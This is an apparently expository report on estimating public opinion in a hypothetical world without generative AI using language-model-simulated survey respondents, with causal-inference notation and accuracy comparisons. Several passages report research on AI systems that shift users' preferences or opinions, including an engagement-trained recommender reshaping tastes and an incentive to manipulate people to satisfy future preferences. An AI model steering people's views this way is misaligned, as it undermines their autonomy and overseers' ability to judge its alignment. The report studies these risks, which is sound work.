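# Using language-model-simulated populations to estimate opinion in a world without AI

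## What is being estimated, and why ask a language model?

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, can answer survey questions as if they were a person of a given age, party or background. Social scientists and polling start-ups already use them this way to predict public opinion without surveying people. The same technique might help estimate what the public would think today if chatbots had never spread.

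Suppose 58 per cent of American adults say yes this year to the survey question "Should the law make it harder to buy a gun?" Some of them have talked about gun laws with a chatbot. Many more have read posts that a chatbot drafted or edited, and the editing can change the opinion a text expresses. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) found that language models nudged texts towards gun control, although they had been told to preserve each writer's meaning. Without chatbots, the figure might still have been 58 per cent, or it might have been 54 or 61. We can't find out by polling, because everyone we could poll has lived through the last four years of chatbot use.

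### Why anyone would want the number

AI alignment, in the usual sense, means making AI systems act in line with human preferences and values. One natural check is to compare what a system favours with what surveys find the public favours. But the system may be changing public opinion. Imagine a chatbot whose answers lean towards stricter gun laws, in a country evenly split on them. Four years later, 58 per cent of the country wants stricter laws. The chatbot now matches public opinion better, though it has not changed. The public may have shifted independently, or the chatbot may have caused the shift. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a standard of alignment based only on whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect people from systems that shape what people want. An earlier paper, *AI Alignment with Changing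 and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), examines which preferences should count when a system can change them. It warns that training a system to satisfy people's future preferences gives it an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

An estimate of opinion without AI would show how much of the rise AI caused. If 57 per cent would have wanted stricter laws anyway, AI had little to do with the rise, but if 50 per cent would have, AI accounts for all of it. The estimate would not show whether that influence was good or bad. A chatbot can change someone's mind by telling them something true about background checks, and a person who keeps their old view because they never heard it is no better informed.

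### The no-AI world and the AI effect

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, argues that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. An "effect of AI" therefore means little until we specify what the world would be like without it. This report compares the actual world with a *no-AI world*, an imagined present in which generative AI (systems that write text or make images on request) never came into wide use after late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

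This working definition stipulates what the no-AI world includes. It keeps search engines and social-media feeds, although both rely on machine learning. It also keeps GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a tool for specialists. It removes the wide use of such models and everything that followed from it, including the news coverage and any effect on jobs. In Switzerland, for example, public acceptance of AI fell between a survey in 2022 and another in 2023, and *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) suggests that news stories about the failures of language models contributed. Any part of the fall that came from those stories counts as an effect of AI under this definition, even though it didn't come from chatbots persuading people. A researcher interested only in persuasion by chatbots would need a narrower comparison and would get a different estimate.

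Some questions make little sense in the no-AI world. People there would answer "Should companies label images made by AI?" if a pollster asked, but only because people answer nearly any question a pollster asks.

The notation comes from statistics. For each adult $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be the answer that person gives in the world as it is, and $Y_i(0)$ the answer the same person would give in the no-AI world. *No-AI opinion* is the distribution of $Y(0)$ across the whole public: so many per cent yes, so many no, so many unsure. The *AI effect* is actual opinion minus no-AI opinion on the same question. If a yes counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, it is a difference between two averages,

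$$\text{AI effect} = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)],$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all adults. With 58 per cent in favour today and 54 per cent in the no-AI world, the AI effect is plus 4 percentage points.

An average can hide opposing changes in opinion. If AI turned one adult in ten towards stricter gun laws and another one in ten against them, the average effect would be zero, even though a fifth of adults had changed their minds. Breaking the figures down by party or age would show some of these changes, but not those that cancel out within a group.

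The 1 and the 0 refer to whole worlds, not to whether a given person uses a chatbot. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) makes the same distinction for public policies. In its notation, a person's outcome is $Y(d, s)$, where $d$ is the person's own treatment and $s$ is their exposure through others. The effect on a whole population is the average of $Y(D_i, S_i) - Y(0,0)$, the actual outcome minus the outcome if nobody had received the treatment directly or been exposed to it through others. No-AI opinion corresponds to $Y(0,0)$.

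### Why nobody can observe no-AI opinion

Nobody can observe both $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ for the same person, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A drug trial gets around this problem by leaving some patients untreated and using their average outcome to estimate what the treated patients' average would have been without the drug.

People who do not use AI chatbots cannot serve as an untreated group, because AI can still influence them through other people. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 49 per cent used chatbots, but the rest read the same feeds and argue with the same relatives. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' mathematical model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of a starting view and the neighbours' opinions after an AI system has reworked them. A small bias in the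 reworking can grow as people pass on what they have absorbed. The model can represent the no-AI case by having the AI transmit every opinion unchanged, but no one can create that condition in a real country.

Contamination of this kind also appears on a smaller scale. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compared researchers who wrote with AI with researchers who did not, some of whom had collaborators who took up AI. Excluding comparison researchers who had worked with AI users before those users took up AI raised the estimated productivity gain for 2025 to about 81 per cent. Excluding those who had worked with AI users at any time raised it to 88 per cent. A likely reason is that the excluded researchers had gained some of the benefit of AI through their co-authors, which had lowered the original estimate.

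Nearly everyone's opinions are exposed to AI's influence, directly or through other people, so no clean comparison group is left. Celli and colleagues show that comparing people can then recover at most the direct effect, which is the difference a person's own treatment makes among people with equal exposure through others. A randomised experiment that gives chatbots to some volunteers and withholds them from the rest has the same limit. It can estimate what a person's own use adds in a society where AI is already widespread, which is worth knowing but differs from what opinion would be in a world without AI.

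### Why old surveys are not enough

Holland's other way around the problem is to measure the outcome before the cause arrives and assume that it would have stayed the same without the cause. For opinion, this means using a 2021 survey as the measure of what people would have thought in 2026 without AI. In June 2026, 52 per cent of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Generative AI surely explains much of those 15 points. The same subtraction would be far less reliable as an estimate of AI's effect on opinion about gun laws, because shootings, elections and court rulings also change that opinion.

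Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) faced this difficulty in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted to know how much a recommender, the system that chooses which videos or posts a user sees, changes what its users like. They considered people's initial preferences a very crude baseline, since tastes change all the time. Instead, they proposed using "natural preference shifts", the way preferences would have moved without the recommender. No data exist on users who can survey all content for themselves, so they approximated these shifts with a recommender that shows items at random. In their simulation, users' preferences also drifted under random recommendations, but in the opposite direction from the way an engagement-seeking recommender pushed them. In that case, a before-and-after comparison would have understated the engagement-seeking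 recommender's influence.

A better use of old surveys is to extend their trend. Celli and colleagues favour such forecasts when spillovers reach everyone, because forecasting doesn't require an unaffected comparison group. But it assumes that the outcome changes in stable and predictable ways, which they warn is hard to defend over the long term. I doubt American political opinion is predictable enough over four years. A forecast based on data ending in 2021 also omits all later events unrelated to AI, which belong in the no-AI world.

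Many questions have no trend to extend. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) examines the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. Most of the survey's questions appeared only once or twice, and its designers tend to add a question after the issue has drawn attention. The question of whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry appeared in seven waves, between 2006 and 2018. Kim and Lee trained a prediction system, partly built on a language model, on the survey's answers and tested it on answers they had held back. When the system was trained on answers to the same question from other years, 73.6 per cent of its estimates of public opinion fell within five percentage points of the real figure, compared with 17.5 per cent when it was trained on no answers to that question. A question that pollsters first asked in 2024 has a further problem, because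 every real answer to it comes from the world with AI.

### What a language model might add

A language model predicts the next word in a text. Given the words "Can you come", it assigns a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas"; given "Can you eat", it rates "bananas" as more likely than "home". The program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Running the same opening many times produces a spread of continuations, which makes the method interesting for studying opinion, where the spread matters as much as the average.

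A *base model* is a language model trained only on a large body of text, such as books, articles, web pages and forum discussions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that predicting such text well requires simulating the people in it, because the next reply in a forum argument depends on who is writing and what that person wants. Developers usually then train the model further on dialogues in which it plays a helpful assistant. This produces a *post-trained model*, the kind used in public chatbots. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found that base models matched public opinion more closely when each run produced one imaginary respondent's answer, while post-trained models were generally better at stating the percentage of people who would give each answer.

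Every model also has a *training cutoff*, the date of the latest text it was trained on. A model with a cutoff before late 2022 was trained on almost no text written by chatbots and on nothing about events since then. A model with a recent cutoff was trained on text about those events, but also on a great deal of text that AI wrote or influenced. The cutoff does not determine which period's opinions a model reproduces. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 with a survey from 2019, and they leave open whether such models reflect one era or a blend of several.

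The idea of questioning a model as if it were a person comes largely from *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022). They gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of real survey participants, with details such as ideology, party, race and age, and had it continue the text with an answer. They call a collection of thousands of these answers a *silicon sample*. To estimate no-AI opinion, a researcher would need such answers from people as they would be in the no-AI world.

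Asking a language model could work if text records how groups reason as well as what they have concluded. Someone who has read thousands of arguments by gun owners can make a decent guess at how they would react to a new proposal. Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024), in *In Silico Sociology*, describe a model with an old training cutoff as a "cultural time capsule". They asked GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019, for liberal and conservative views on masks, lockdowns and vaccine mandates, and its answers anticipated the partisan divide over COVID-19 far more often than chance would. If a model trained on old text can apply a group's reasoning to a new issue, it might be able to do the same for the issues of 2026.

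One objection is that simulating respondents predicts opinion but does not measure it. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, ties measurement to something that exists and can be quantified, whereas a forecast concerns a quantity that does not exist yet. A statistician can forecast an election well from economic growth and the president's approval rating without talking to a single voter, but the forecast does not measure anyone's opinion. Pollsters also adjust their raw results with predictive models, so the distinction is not sharp, but it is easy to overlook entirely. Weatherby and Recht, in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, describe an Axios story that reported "findings" about Americans' trust in their doctors and nurses from a computer simulation by the start-up Aaru, in which no people took part. Simulated respondents can also predict badly. Smith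 and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that they estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

No-AI opinion fits neither of Recht's categories well. We can't measure the public of a world without AI, and no later result will show what it thinks, so any estimate is a prediction that, unlike an election forecast, nobody can score directly. The estimate would also come from a generative AI system, which raises a worry about circularity.

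## How would the estimate be made?

A researcher could estimate no-AI opinion by producing a silicon sample in the usual way, but with simulated people who live in a world without AI. Social scientists have produced silicon samples since 2022. Several designs exist for removing AI from the simulated world, but no published study appears to have used any of them to estimate a real public's opinion.

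### From a population to a percentage

The procedure starts with a *population frame*, a description of the public whose opinion the researcher wants to know. For American adults, this could be a census table that counts people by age, sex, education level and state. A current table will do, because the no-AI world contains almost the same adults as the real one. Party and ideology need more care, because AI may have changed them. If chatbots have turned some Republicans into independents since 2022, today's party shares include part of the AI effect. Party shares from a 2021 survey avoid this problem but miss later changes that had nothing to do with AI.

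The researcher then writes personas to fill the frame. Argyle and colleagues wrote one for each real participant in several American surveys, including the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. They put each participant's traits into a fixed template: "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." They left out the sentence about income if the participant had not reported one. For one test, they instead used an interview format containing eleven survey questions with the participant's real answers, and GPT-3 answered a twelfth.

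This requires a record for every participant, which a researcher doesn't have before running a survey. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) needed only group totals. They built each persona by drawing eight traits, such as race, age, party and church attendance, separately from the group's distribution of each trait. Separate draws ignore the links between traits, so the method produces too many liberal Republicans. In a test on the 2020 presidential election, the simulated vote shares were still close to the real ones. The method is useful for a no-AI estimate because a researcher could combine the age structure of 2026 with the party shares of 2021.

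Personas can also be much longer. *Anamnesis* (2026) describes a survey platform that gives each simulated respondent a written life story and matches it to a real respondent with similar demographics. It is unclear whether the extra detail helps. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared many ways of configuring a silicon sample, and the ones that most often did best used little or no demographic information. This casts doubt on the method's premise that the right description of a person leads the model to produce the right opinions.

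The next step is to ask the simulated people the question, preferably in the words a pollster would use. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) took eight policy questions from Korean national surveys and had 640 personas choose between two positions on each. The study randomised the order of the positions, which is sensible because models tend to favour options based on where they appear in a list.

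A researcher can sample one answer from the model for each persona and count the results. If 540 of 1,000 personas say yes to stricter gun laws, the estimate is 54 per cent. Another method is to use the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a persona followed by "In 2016, I voted for". They added up the probabilities of "Donald", "Trump" and variants such as "TRUMP", did the same for the other candidate, and rescaled the two totals to sum to one. With totals of 0.30 and 0.20, that persona would have a 60 per cent chance of voting for Trump. A researcher can also skip the personas and ask the model directly what percentage of American adults would support stricter gun laws.

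The last step is to weight the answers and add them up. People who write online do not resemble the whole public, so a model's unprompted answers would overrepresent some groups. Argyle and colleagues' correction takes the answers from the model and the composition of the public from a survey:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_b P(\text{yes} \mid b)\,P(b).$$

Here $b$ is a type of person, $P(\text{yes} \mid b)$ is the model's estimate of how often such people say yes, and $P(b)$ is their share of the population. Suppose 30 per cent of adults own guns, and 40 per cent of gun owners say yes, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else. The overall estimate is $0.3 \times 40 + 0.7 \times 60 = 54$ per cent. If gun owners wrote half the text about guns on the internet, an unweighted estimate might be 50 per cent.

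Weighting corrects the mix of simulated people but not wrong answers simulated for a given type of person. In the Korean study, reweighting the personas to match the real survey's composition barely changed the results.

### Emulating respondents or estimating percentages

Researchers can get a percentage from a model by asking it to answer as each of many individuals and counting the answers, or by asking it to state the percentage directly. Grief-Albert and colleagues call the first method *emulation* and the second *estimation*, and argue that confusing the two explains much of the disagreement about whether silicon samples work.

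The study tested three pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey. For emulation, a base model continued an interview transcript in which the participant had already stated a trait such as their political party, while a post-trained model was told to answer as a person with that trait. Each model produced 100 free-text answers per question, and another language model sorted these into the survey's answer options. For estimation, the models directly estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option.

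The researchers scored the results by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the true split is 54 per cent yes and 46 per cent no, an estimate of 60 and 40 has a distance of 0.06. The table gives each model's average distance from the real answers.

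| Model family | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The base models were much better at emulation, while the post-trained models were better at estimation in only two of the three families. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger commercial model tested only on estimation, scored 0.14. Giving every answer option an equal share scores 0.27, and by this measure the base models' emulation was hardly better than that. The base models did better on a second measure that penalises near misses less. They also kept the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans at about 70 per cent of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

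Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, attribute the poor emulation to post-training, which concentrates a model's probabilities on a single answer. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 per cent of attempts. When they told it to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, it answered A in all 200 attempts, although it could describe the 70–30 split correctly. Using personas did not solve the problem. They repeated combinations of persona and question 50 times each, and for 57 per cent of these combinations GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. Across 100 Pew questions, the personas' combined answers were a distance of 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 when the model was asked for the distribution directly. Varying the wording, the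 order of the options and the position of the persona in the prompt reduced the personas' distance to 0.36.

These results suggest that a researcher using a current chatbot should ask it for percentages. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) makes a similar suggestion, but on the grounds that a model predicting as an expert, rather than playing a character, may be less likely to tailor its answers to please the user.

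However, direct estimation has a weakness when applied to no-AI opinion, which these tests could not reveal. A model can learn real poll results from its training text, but nobody has polled the no-AI world. To state a percentage for it, the model would have to infer how AI has changed opinion, and it might just repeat what commentators have written about that. Jang and colleagues caution that nobody can verify in advance how accurate the described percentages are for a new population without real survey data. Emulation depends less on the model's assumptions about AI, since each simulated person only has to answer a question about guns. This favours base models, provided their emulation improves.

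### Four ways to take AI out

In the simplest design, the researcher tells a current model that generative AI never came into wide use, describes a persona and asks about gun laws. The researcher doesn't have to brief the model on events up to its training cutoff, but the instruction doesn't remove what the model has learned from text written in a world with AI.

A pre-AI model is trained only on text from before generative AI came into wide use, so it has no knowledge of the effects of that use to ignore. Without more recent information, however, it would reproduce the opinions of 2021 or 2022 and be out of date, like an old survey. The researcher would have to give it a summary of later events that leaves out AI and its consequences. Many items in the summary would be guesswork. For example, investment in AI has affected share prices and electricity demand, so someone would have to decide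 what the economic news of 2025 would have been without it.

In both designs, each simulated person answers alone. A simulated society would instead start with personas that hold the opinions people reported in 2022 surveys. The personas would receive news month by month and talk to one another until they reached 2026, with no AI in their world. This design accounts for opinions spreading from person to person, which a single briefing leaves out. But each month's errors carry over into the next, so they can build up over the four years.

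The remaining design uses a statistical model instead of a language model that simulates people. The researcher fits the model to records of what people saw and how their preferences then changed, then reruns it without the AI's contribution. Carroll and colleagues have developed this design in the most detail, for recommender systems.

### Learning how preferences change

Carroll and colleagues wanted to predict how a new recommender would change users' tastes before a company released it. Their method uses logs from earlier recommenders, which record the list of items each user saw at each step and the one the user chose. The logs don't record tastes, so the researchers assume a rule linking tastes to choices. They write a user's tastes at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, and an item as another list $x$. The item's value to the user is $u_t^\top x$, the sum of the products of matching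 numbers, which is large when item and tastes agree. Among items equally common in the list shown, the chance that the user picks $x$ is proportional to $e^{\beta u_t^\top x}$, where $\beta$ sets how consistently people follow their tastes.

A neural network then takes a user's history and predicts the user's next preferences as a probability distribution. The researchers train it until the choices implied by those preferences match those in the logs. To test a new recommender, they let it select a list, draw a simulated choice from the network, add both to the history and repeat. They can then run the same loop with a different recommender to estimate how the same users' tastes would have developed under its influence.

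The method also needs a baseline, and the researchers call the changes they are prepared to trust *safe shifts*. They use both the user's initial preferences and the natural shift under random recommendations. They measure how far a recommender has pushed a user from the baseline by the sum

$$D = \sum_t E\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chose at step $t$, $u_t$ is the user's actual taste at that point and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the taste the user would have had under the baseline. $D$ is large when people enjoy what they choose only because the recommender has changed them.

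This comparison can also serve as a penalty during training. An ordinary recommender maximises the value of its items to users as they are now. The penalised version also counts the items' value to users as they were at the start and as they would have become under random recommendations. In the experiments, all three had equal weight.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could know the true preferences only in simulation. The users' tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer. Their choices were also more predictable when they had certain tastes, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift them towards those tastes. A recommender trained for long-term engagement did this. Over ten steps, its items were worth 7.49 to users with the tastes it had shaped, but −1.09 to the same users with the tastes they would have had under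 random recommendations. For a penalised recommender, the figures were 5.28 and 4.57. It produced less engagement, but users would have liked its choices even without its influence.

Those recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A company could not experiment so freely on its customers, so the researchers also trained recommenders on the neural network's imitation of the users, which the network had learned from 7,500 logged histories. The penalised recommender trained this way did almost as well, at 5.48 and 4.43.

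The network was much less reliable at measuring the size of the influence. For the first unpenalised recommender, the true distance from the natural baseline was 7.49 − (−1.09), or about 8.6. The network's estimates, 5.58 and 2.05, give a distance of about 3.5, less than half the true one. It overestimated the penalised recommender's influence, giving about 1.5 when the true figure was 0.7. It still ranked the two correctly, which may be enough for a company choosing between recommenders, but an estimate of no-AI opinion needs the size of the effect.

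The method has other limits outside the simulation. It depends on an assumed rule for how people make choices, and Carroll and colleagues expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways, partly through their beliefs about the world. Applying the method to generative AI would require records of what chatbots told people and how much AI-written text they read, alongside their opinions over several years. A recommender's log comes close to such a record for one website, but nobody has one for a country. The model also follows each user separately, so one person's changed opinion can't influence a neighbour.

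It also isn't obvious what should replace the AI. Swapping a recommender system for one that picks items at random would still leave people with a recommender. Without chatbots, people would have spent the time with search engines, newspapers or friends, each of which would have influenced them differently.

### Proposals with a similar baseline

Parts of several related proposals are useful for making the no-AI estimate. Some calculate what people's preferences would have been under different conditions, and others use simulated people as a standard for AI.

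Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, want to train AI systems that have no incentive to manipulate people. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it ought to be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. They propose rewarding a system only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

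In their simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. Pushing the person in and taking the short path earns 10 points, while going the long way earns 1. Under a path-specific objective, training scores each action as if the person were still standing on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

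For political beliefs, the score would be calculated from the beliefs people would have held if the system had taken some default action. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to set this baseline. Designers can freeze beliefs at their starting point, apply a rule for how beliefs normally develop, or simulate the whole process under a default policy they trust. These closely match using a 2021 survey, extending its trend, and simulating the no-AI world. The researchers consider full simulation the most principled, if the designers can simulate the system well enough. They also note that experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects beyond a single step, so any estimate requires further assumptions.

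In the paper's own recommender simulation, all three baselines slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the simulated default policy slightly ahead, but none stopped it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. Removing a system's incentive to influence people therefore does not remove its influence, so it would not produce the opinions people would hold without AI.

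Researchers have already trained a language model to match a simulated public. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to settle a public question. They simulated the assembly by drawing six profiles for each question from 2023 census data, with age, occupation, income and state, and assigning each a party, Democrat or Republican with equal probability. Answering as each of the six in turn, a Llama model chose between two outcomes, such as a national carbon tax and a cut in global poverty. The researchers then trained a smaller Llama model to match the share of votes for each outcome, using questions from a set of 12,746. On questions held back from training, the smaller model's agreement with the simulated assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

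The simulated citizens voted without discussing anything, although discussion is the main point of a citizens' assembly. Six votes are also too few for a precise estimate. If the simulated public were evenly split on a question, chance alone would typically move the result by about 20 percentage points. A more important problem for this purpose is that the method has no AI-free baseline. The citizens' opinions are whatever the Llama model produces for people in 2023, including any influence AI has had on them, and training other models on these opinions could pass that influence on.

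*Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making* (2026) describes a method closer in form to the one needed here. Its system extracts a description of a public event from the available data, holds that description fixed, substitutes a different intervention and projects how public opinion would then have developed. Removing generative AI is much harder than replacing a single intervention in one event, because AI has affected nearly every event since 2022.

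None of these works estimates opinion in a no-AI world. Carroll and colleagues remove one recommender, Farquhar and colleagues remove one system's incentive, and Mazeika and colleagues remove nothing. Even if we had a good estimate, it would still be unclear how to use it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and found that each one either tends to permit undesirable influence or is too cautious. Treating every departure from no-AI opinion as damage would be too cautious.

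### Gap estimates and paired estimates

To estimate the AI effect, the researcher subtracts the percentage simulated for the no-AI world from the percentage for the world as it is. In the *gap estimate*, the percentage for the world as it is comes from a real poll conducted today. In the *paired estimate*, it comes from a second simulation with the same personas and question.

Suppose 53 per cent of adults support a higher minimum wage and 50 per cent would support it in the no-AI world, so AI has raised support by 3 points. Suppose also that the simulator overstates support by 6 points in both worlds, perhaps because supporters of a higher minimum wage write more online. The simulated figures will then be 59 per cent for the actual world and 56 per cent for the no-AI world. The gap estimate subtracts the simulated no-AI figure from the real figure for the actual world, giving 53 − 56 = −3,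 which wrongly implies that AI reduced support. The paired estimate subtracts it from the simulated figure for the actual world, giving 59 − 56 = 3, which is correct.

In general, let $A$ be actual opinion and $N$ no-AI opinion, and let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be the simulator's errors in the worlds with and without AI. Then

$$\text{gap estimate} = A - (N + e_0) = (A - N) - e_0,$$

$$\text{paired estimate} = (A + e_1) - (N + e_0) = (A - N) + (e_1 - e_0).$$

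The gap estimate is off by the simulator's full error about the no-AI world. The paired estimate is off only by the difference between the simulator's errors about the two worlds, so even a badly biased simulator gives the right answer if its bias is the same in both. In the next table, the true effect stays at plus 3 while the error in the no-AI world varies.

| Error with AI | Error without AI | Simulated, with AI | Simulated, without AI | Gap estimate | Paired estimate |
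|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +6 | 59 | 56 | −3 | +3 |
| +6 | +8 | 59 | 58 | −5 | +1 |
| +6 | +4 | 59 | 54 | −1 | +5 |
| +6 | 0 | 59 | 50 | +3 | +9 |

If the errors differ by 2 points, the paired estimate is 1 or 5 points instead of the true 3. Neither is absurd, but an estimate of 1 would lead a reader to dismiss AI's influence on this question, and an estimate of 5 would nearly double it. If the error in the no-AI world exceeded the other by more than 3 points, the paired estimate would have the wrong sign too. Estimating an AI effect of a few points therefore requires the two errors to match to within about a point.

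There are good reasons to expect a mismatch. A model has been trained on a great deal of text from the actual world of recent years and none from a 2026 without AI. Mentioning the absence of AI in a prompt may also change the kind of person the model simulates, such as making them older or less interested in technology, even if the stated age and occupation stay the same. If the model ignores the instruction entirely, the result will be 59 per cent in both worlds and the paired estimate will be exactly zero, which looks like a finding that AI has had no effect.

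The last row of the table could describe a pre-AI model. Because its training data predates widespread AI, it might portray the no-AI world well and the actual one badly, and in that case the gap estimate is the better choice. Making a pair is also harder with such a model. The researcher would have to add information about the arrival of chatbots to the prompt or compare the model with a newer one, which would differ in more than its exposure to AI. The other three designs are easy to pair, because the researcher can change the instruction, add AI to the simulated society or switch AI's influence back on.

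A poll can measure one of the two errors. If the simulator gives 59 per cent for the actual world and a good poll gives 53, then $e_1$ is 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points from the simulated no-AI figure before calculating the gap gives 53 − (56 − 6) = 3, which is the same as the paired estimate. Without this correction, the two methods always differ by exactly $e_1$, so their agreement shows only that the simulator is accurate about present opinion. No poll can measure the other error, $e_0$, because the no-AI public doesn't exist.

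## How well do simulated respondents match real opinion?

Researchers have compared simulated answers with real polls since 2022. These comparisons are our best guide to how far off a simulator is likely to be about the no-AI world. Whether a simulation counts as accurate depends on what it is supposed to match.

### Four standards of fidelity

The least demanding standard is matching the average. Suppose 100 people rate their support for stricter gun laws from 0 to 10, and half answer 2 and half answer 8. The average is 5, so a simulation in which all 100 people answer 5 meets this standard.

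It also portrays a divided public as unanimous. Matching the *spread* of opinion as well would require half the simulated people to answer 2 and the other half 8. Spread matters for the AI effect because AI might make opinion more or less divided without changing the average.

A simulation can match the average and spread of real opinion but fail to match *subgroups*, because it assigns the opinions to the wrong people. Suppose 50 of the 100 people live in cities and 50 in the countryside. In the cities 40 people answer 8, in the countryside 10 do, and everyone else answers 2. If every simulated city dweller answers 8 and every simulated country dweller answers 2, the overall totals still match, but the gap between the two groups' averages is 6 points instead of 3.6.

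The most demanding standard concerns *how each person's answers to different questions are related*. Suppose half of the 100 people support a higher minimum wage, including 35 of the 50 who want stricter gun laws. A simulation in which the same 50 people support both policies could match every percentage on both questions, in both the city and the countryside. But it would contain nobody like the 15 real people who want stricter gun laws but don't support a higher minimum wage.

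Accuracy within groups matters even when estimating a single percentage, because errors in different groups can cancel and make the average right by luck. If a simulator overstates support for gun laws by 8 points among Democrats and understates it by 8 points among an equal number of Republicans, the total is still correct. In the no-AI world, the errors or the parties might differ in size, and the errors would no longer cancel.

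### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Argyle and colleagues' silicon samples did well by most of these standards. Across three presidential elections, GPT-3's simulated votes had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with the votes that the same people reported, according to the online review *AI-generated survey data*, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The links between variables, such as ideology and vote, also had nearly the right strength, with an average discrepancy of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. But vote choice is an easy case because the personas stated each person's party and ideology, and it is easy to guess how a strong Republican voted.

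In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with the public's on 1,498 Pew survey questions covering many subjects. Their measure accounts for how far apart two answers are, so it treats "agree" as closer to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree". They found a gap between the models and American demographic groups about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. It persisted when they told a model which group to answer for.

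ChatGPT then made silicon samples cheap to produce. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had it adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm. Its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies for 2016 to 2020, but varied less from person to person than the real ratings did. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt and on when the researchers ran it. Too little variation is a serious fault even when the average is right, because pollsters use variation to calculate their margin of error, so a simulated poll with artificially similar respondents will look more precise than it is.

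### Heavily polled questions and new ones

Much of the recent evidence on averages comes from Verasight, an American firm that sells surveys of humans and so has a commercial interest in simulated ones failing. It uses the standard method, with personas based on real people.

The firm's first test simulated answers about Donald Trump's approval and the generic ballot, which asks which party people would vote for in Congress. The simulated figures missed the real ones by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes these results. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump. It also produced almost no "don't know" answers, which about 3 per cent of people gave.

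An error of 4 points is respectable, but Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* attributes such results to the use of questions that pollsters ask often and that divide people sharply by party. In a later paper, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns ran four experiments that copied popular industry methods. A simulator called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on the generic ballot, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

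Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a real poll, the same increase would cut the error due to chance in selecting respondents by about two thirds. The simulator's errors came from the model, so adding respondents repeated them. Using newer models, combining several models and adding live news did not help either, and some of these changes made the answers worse.

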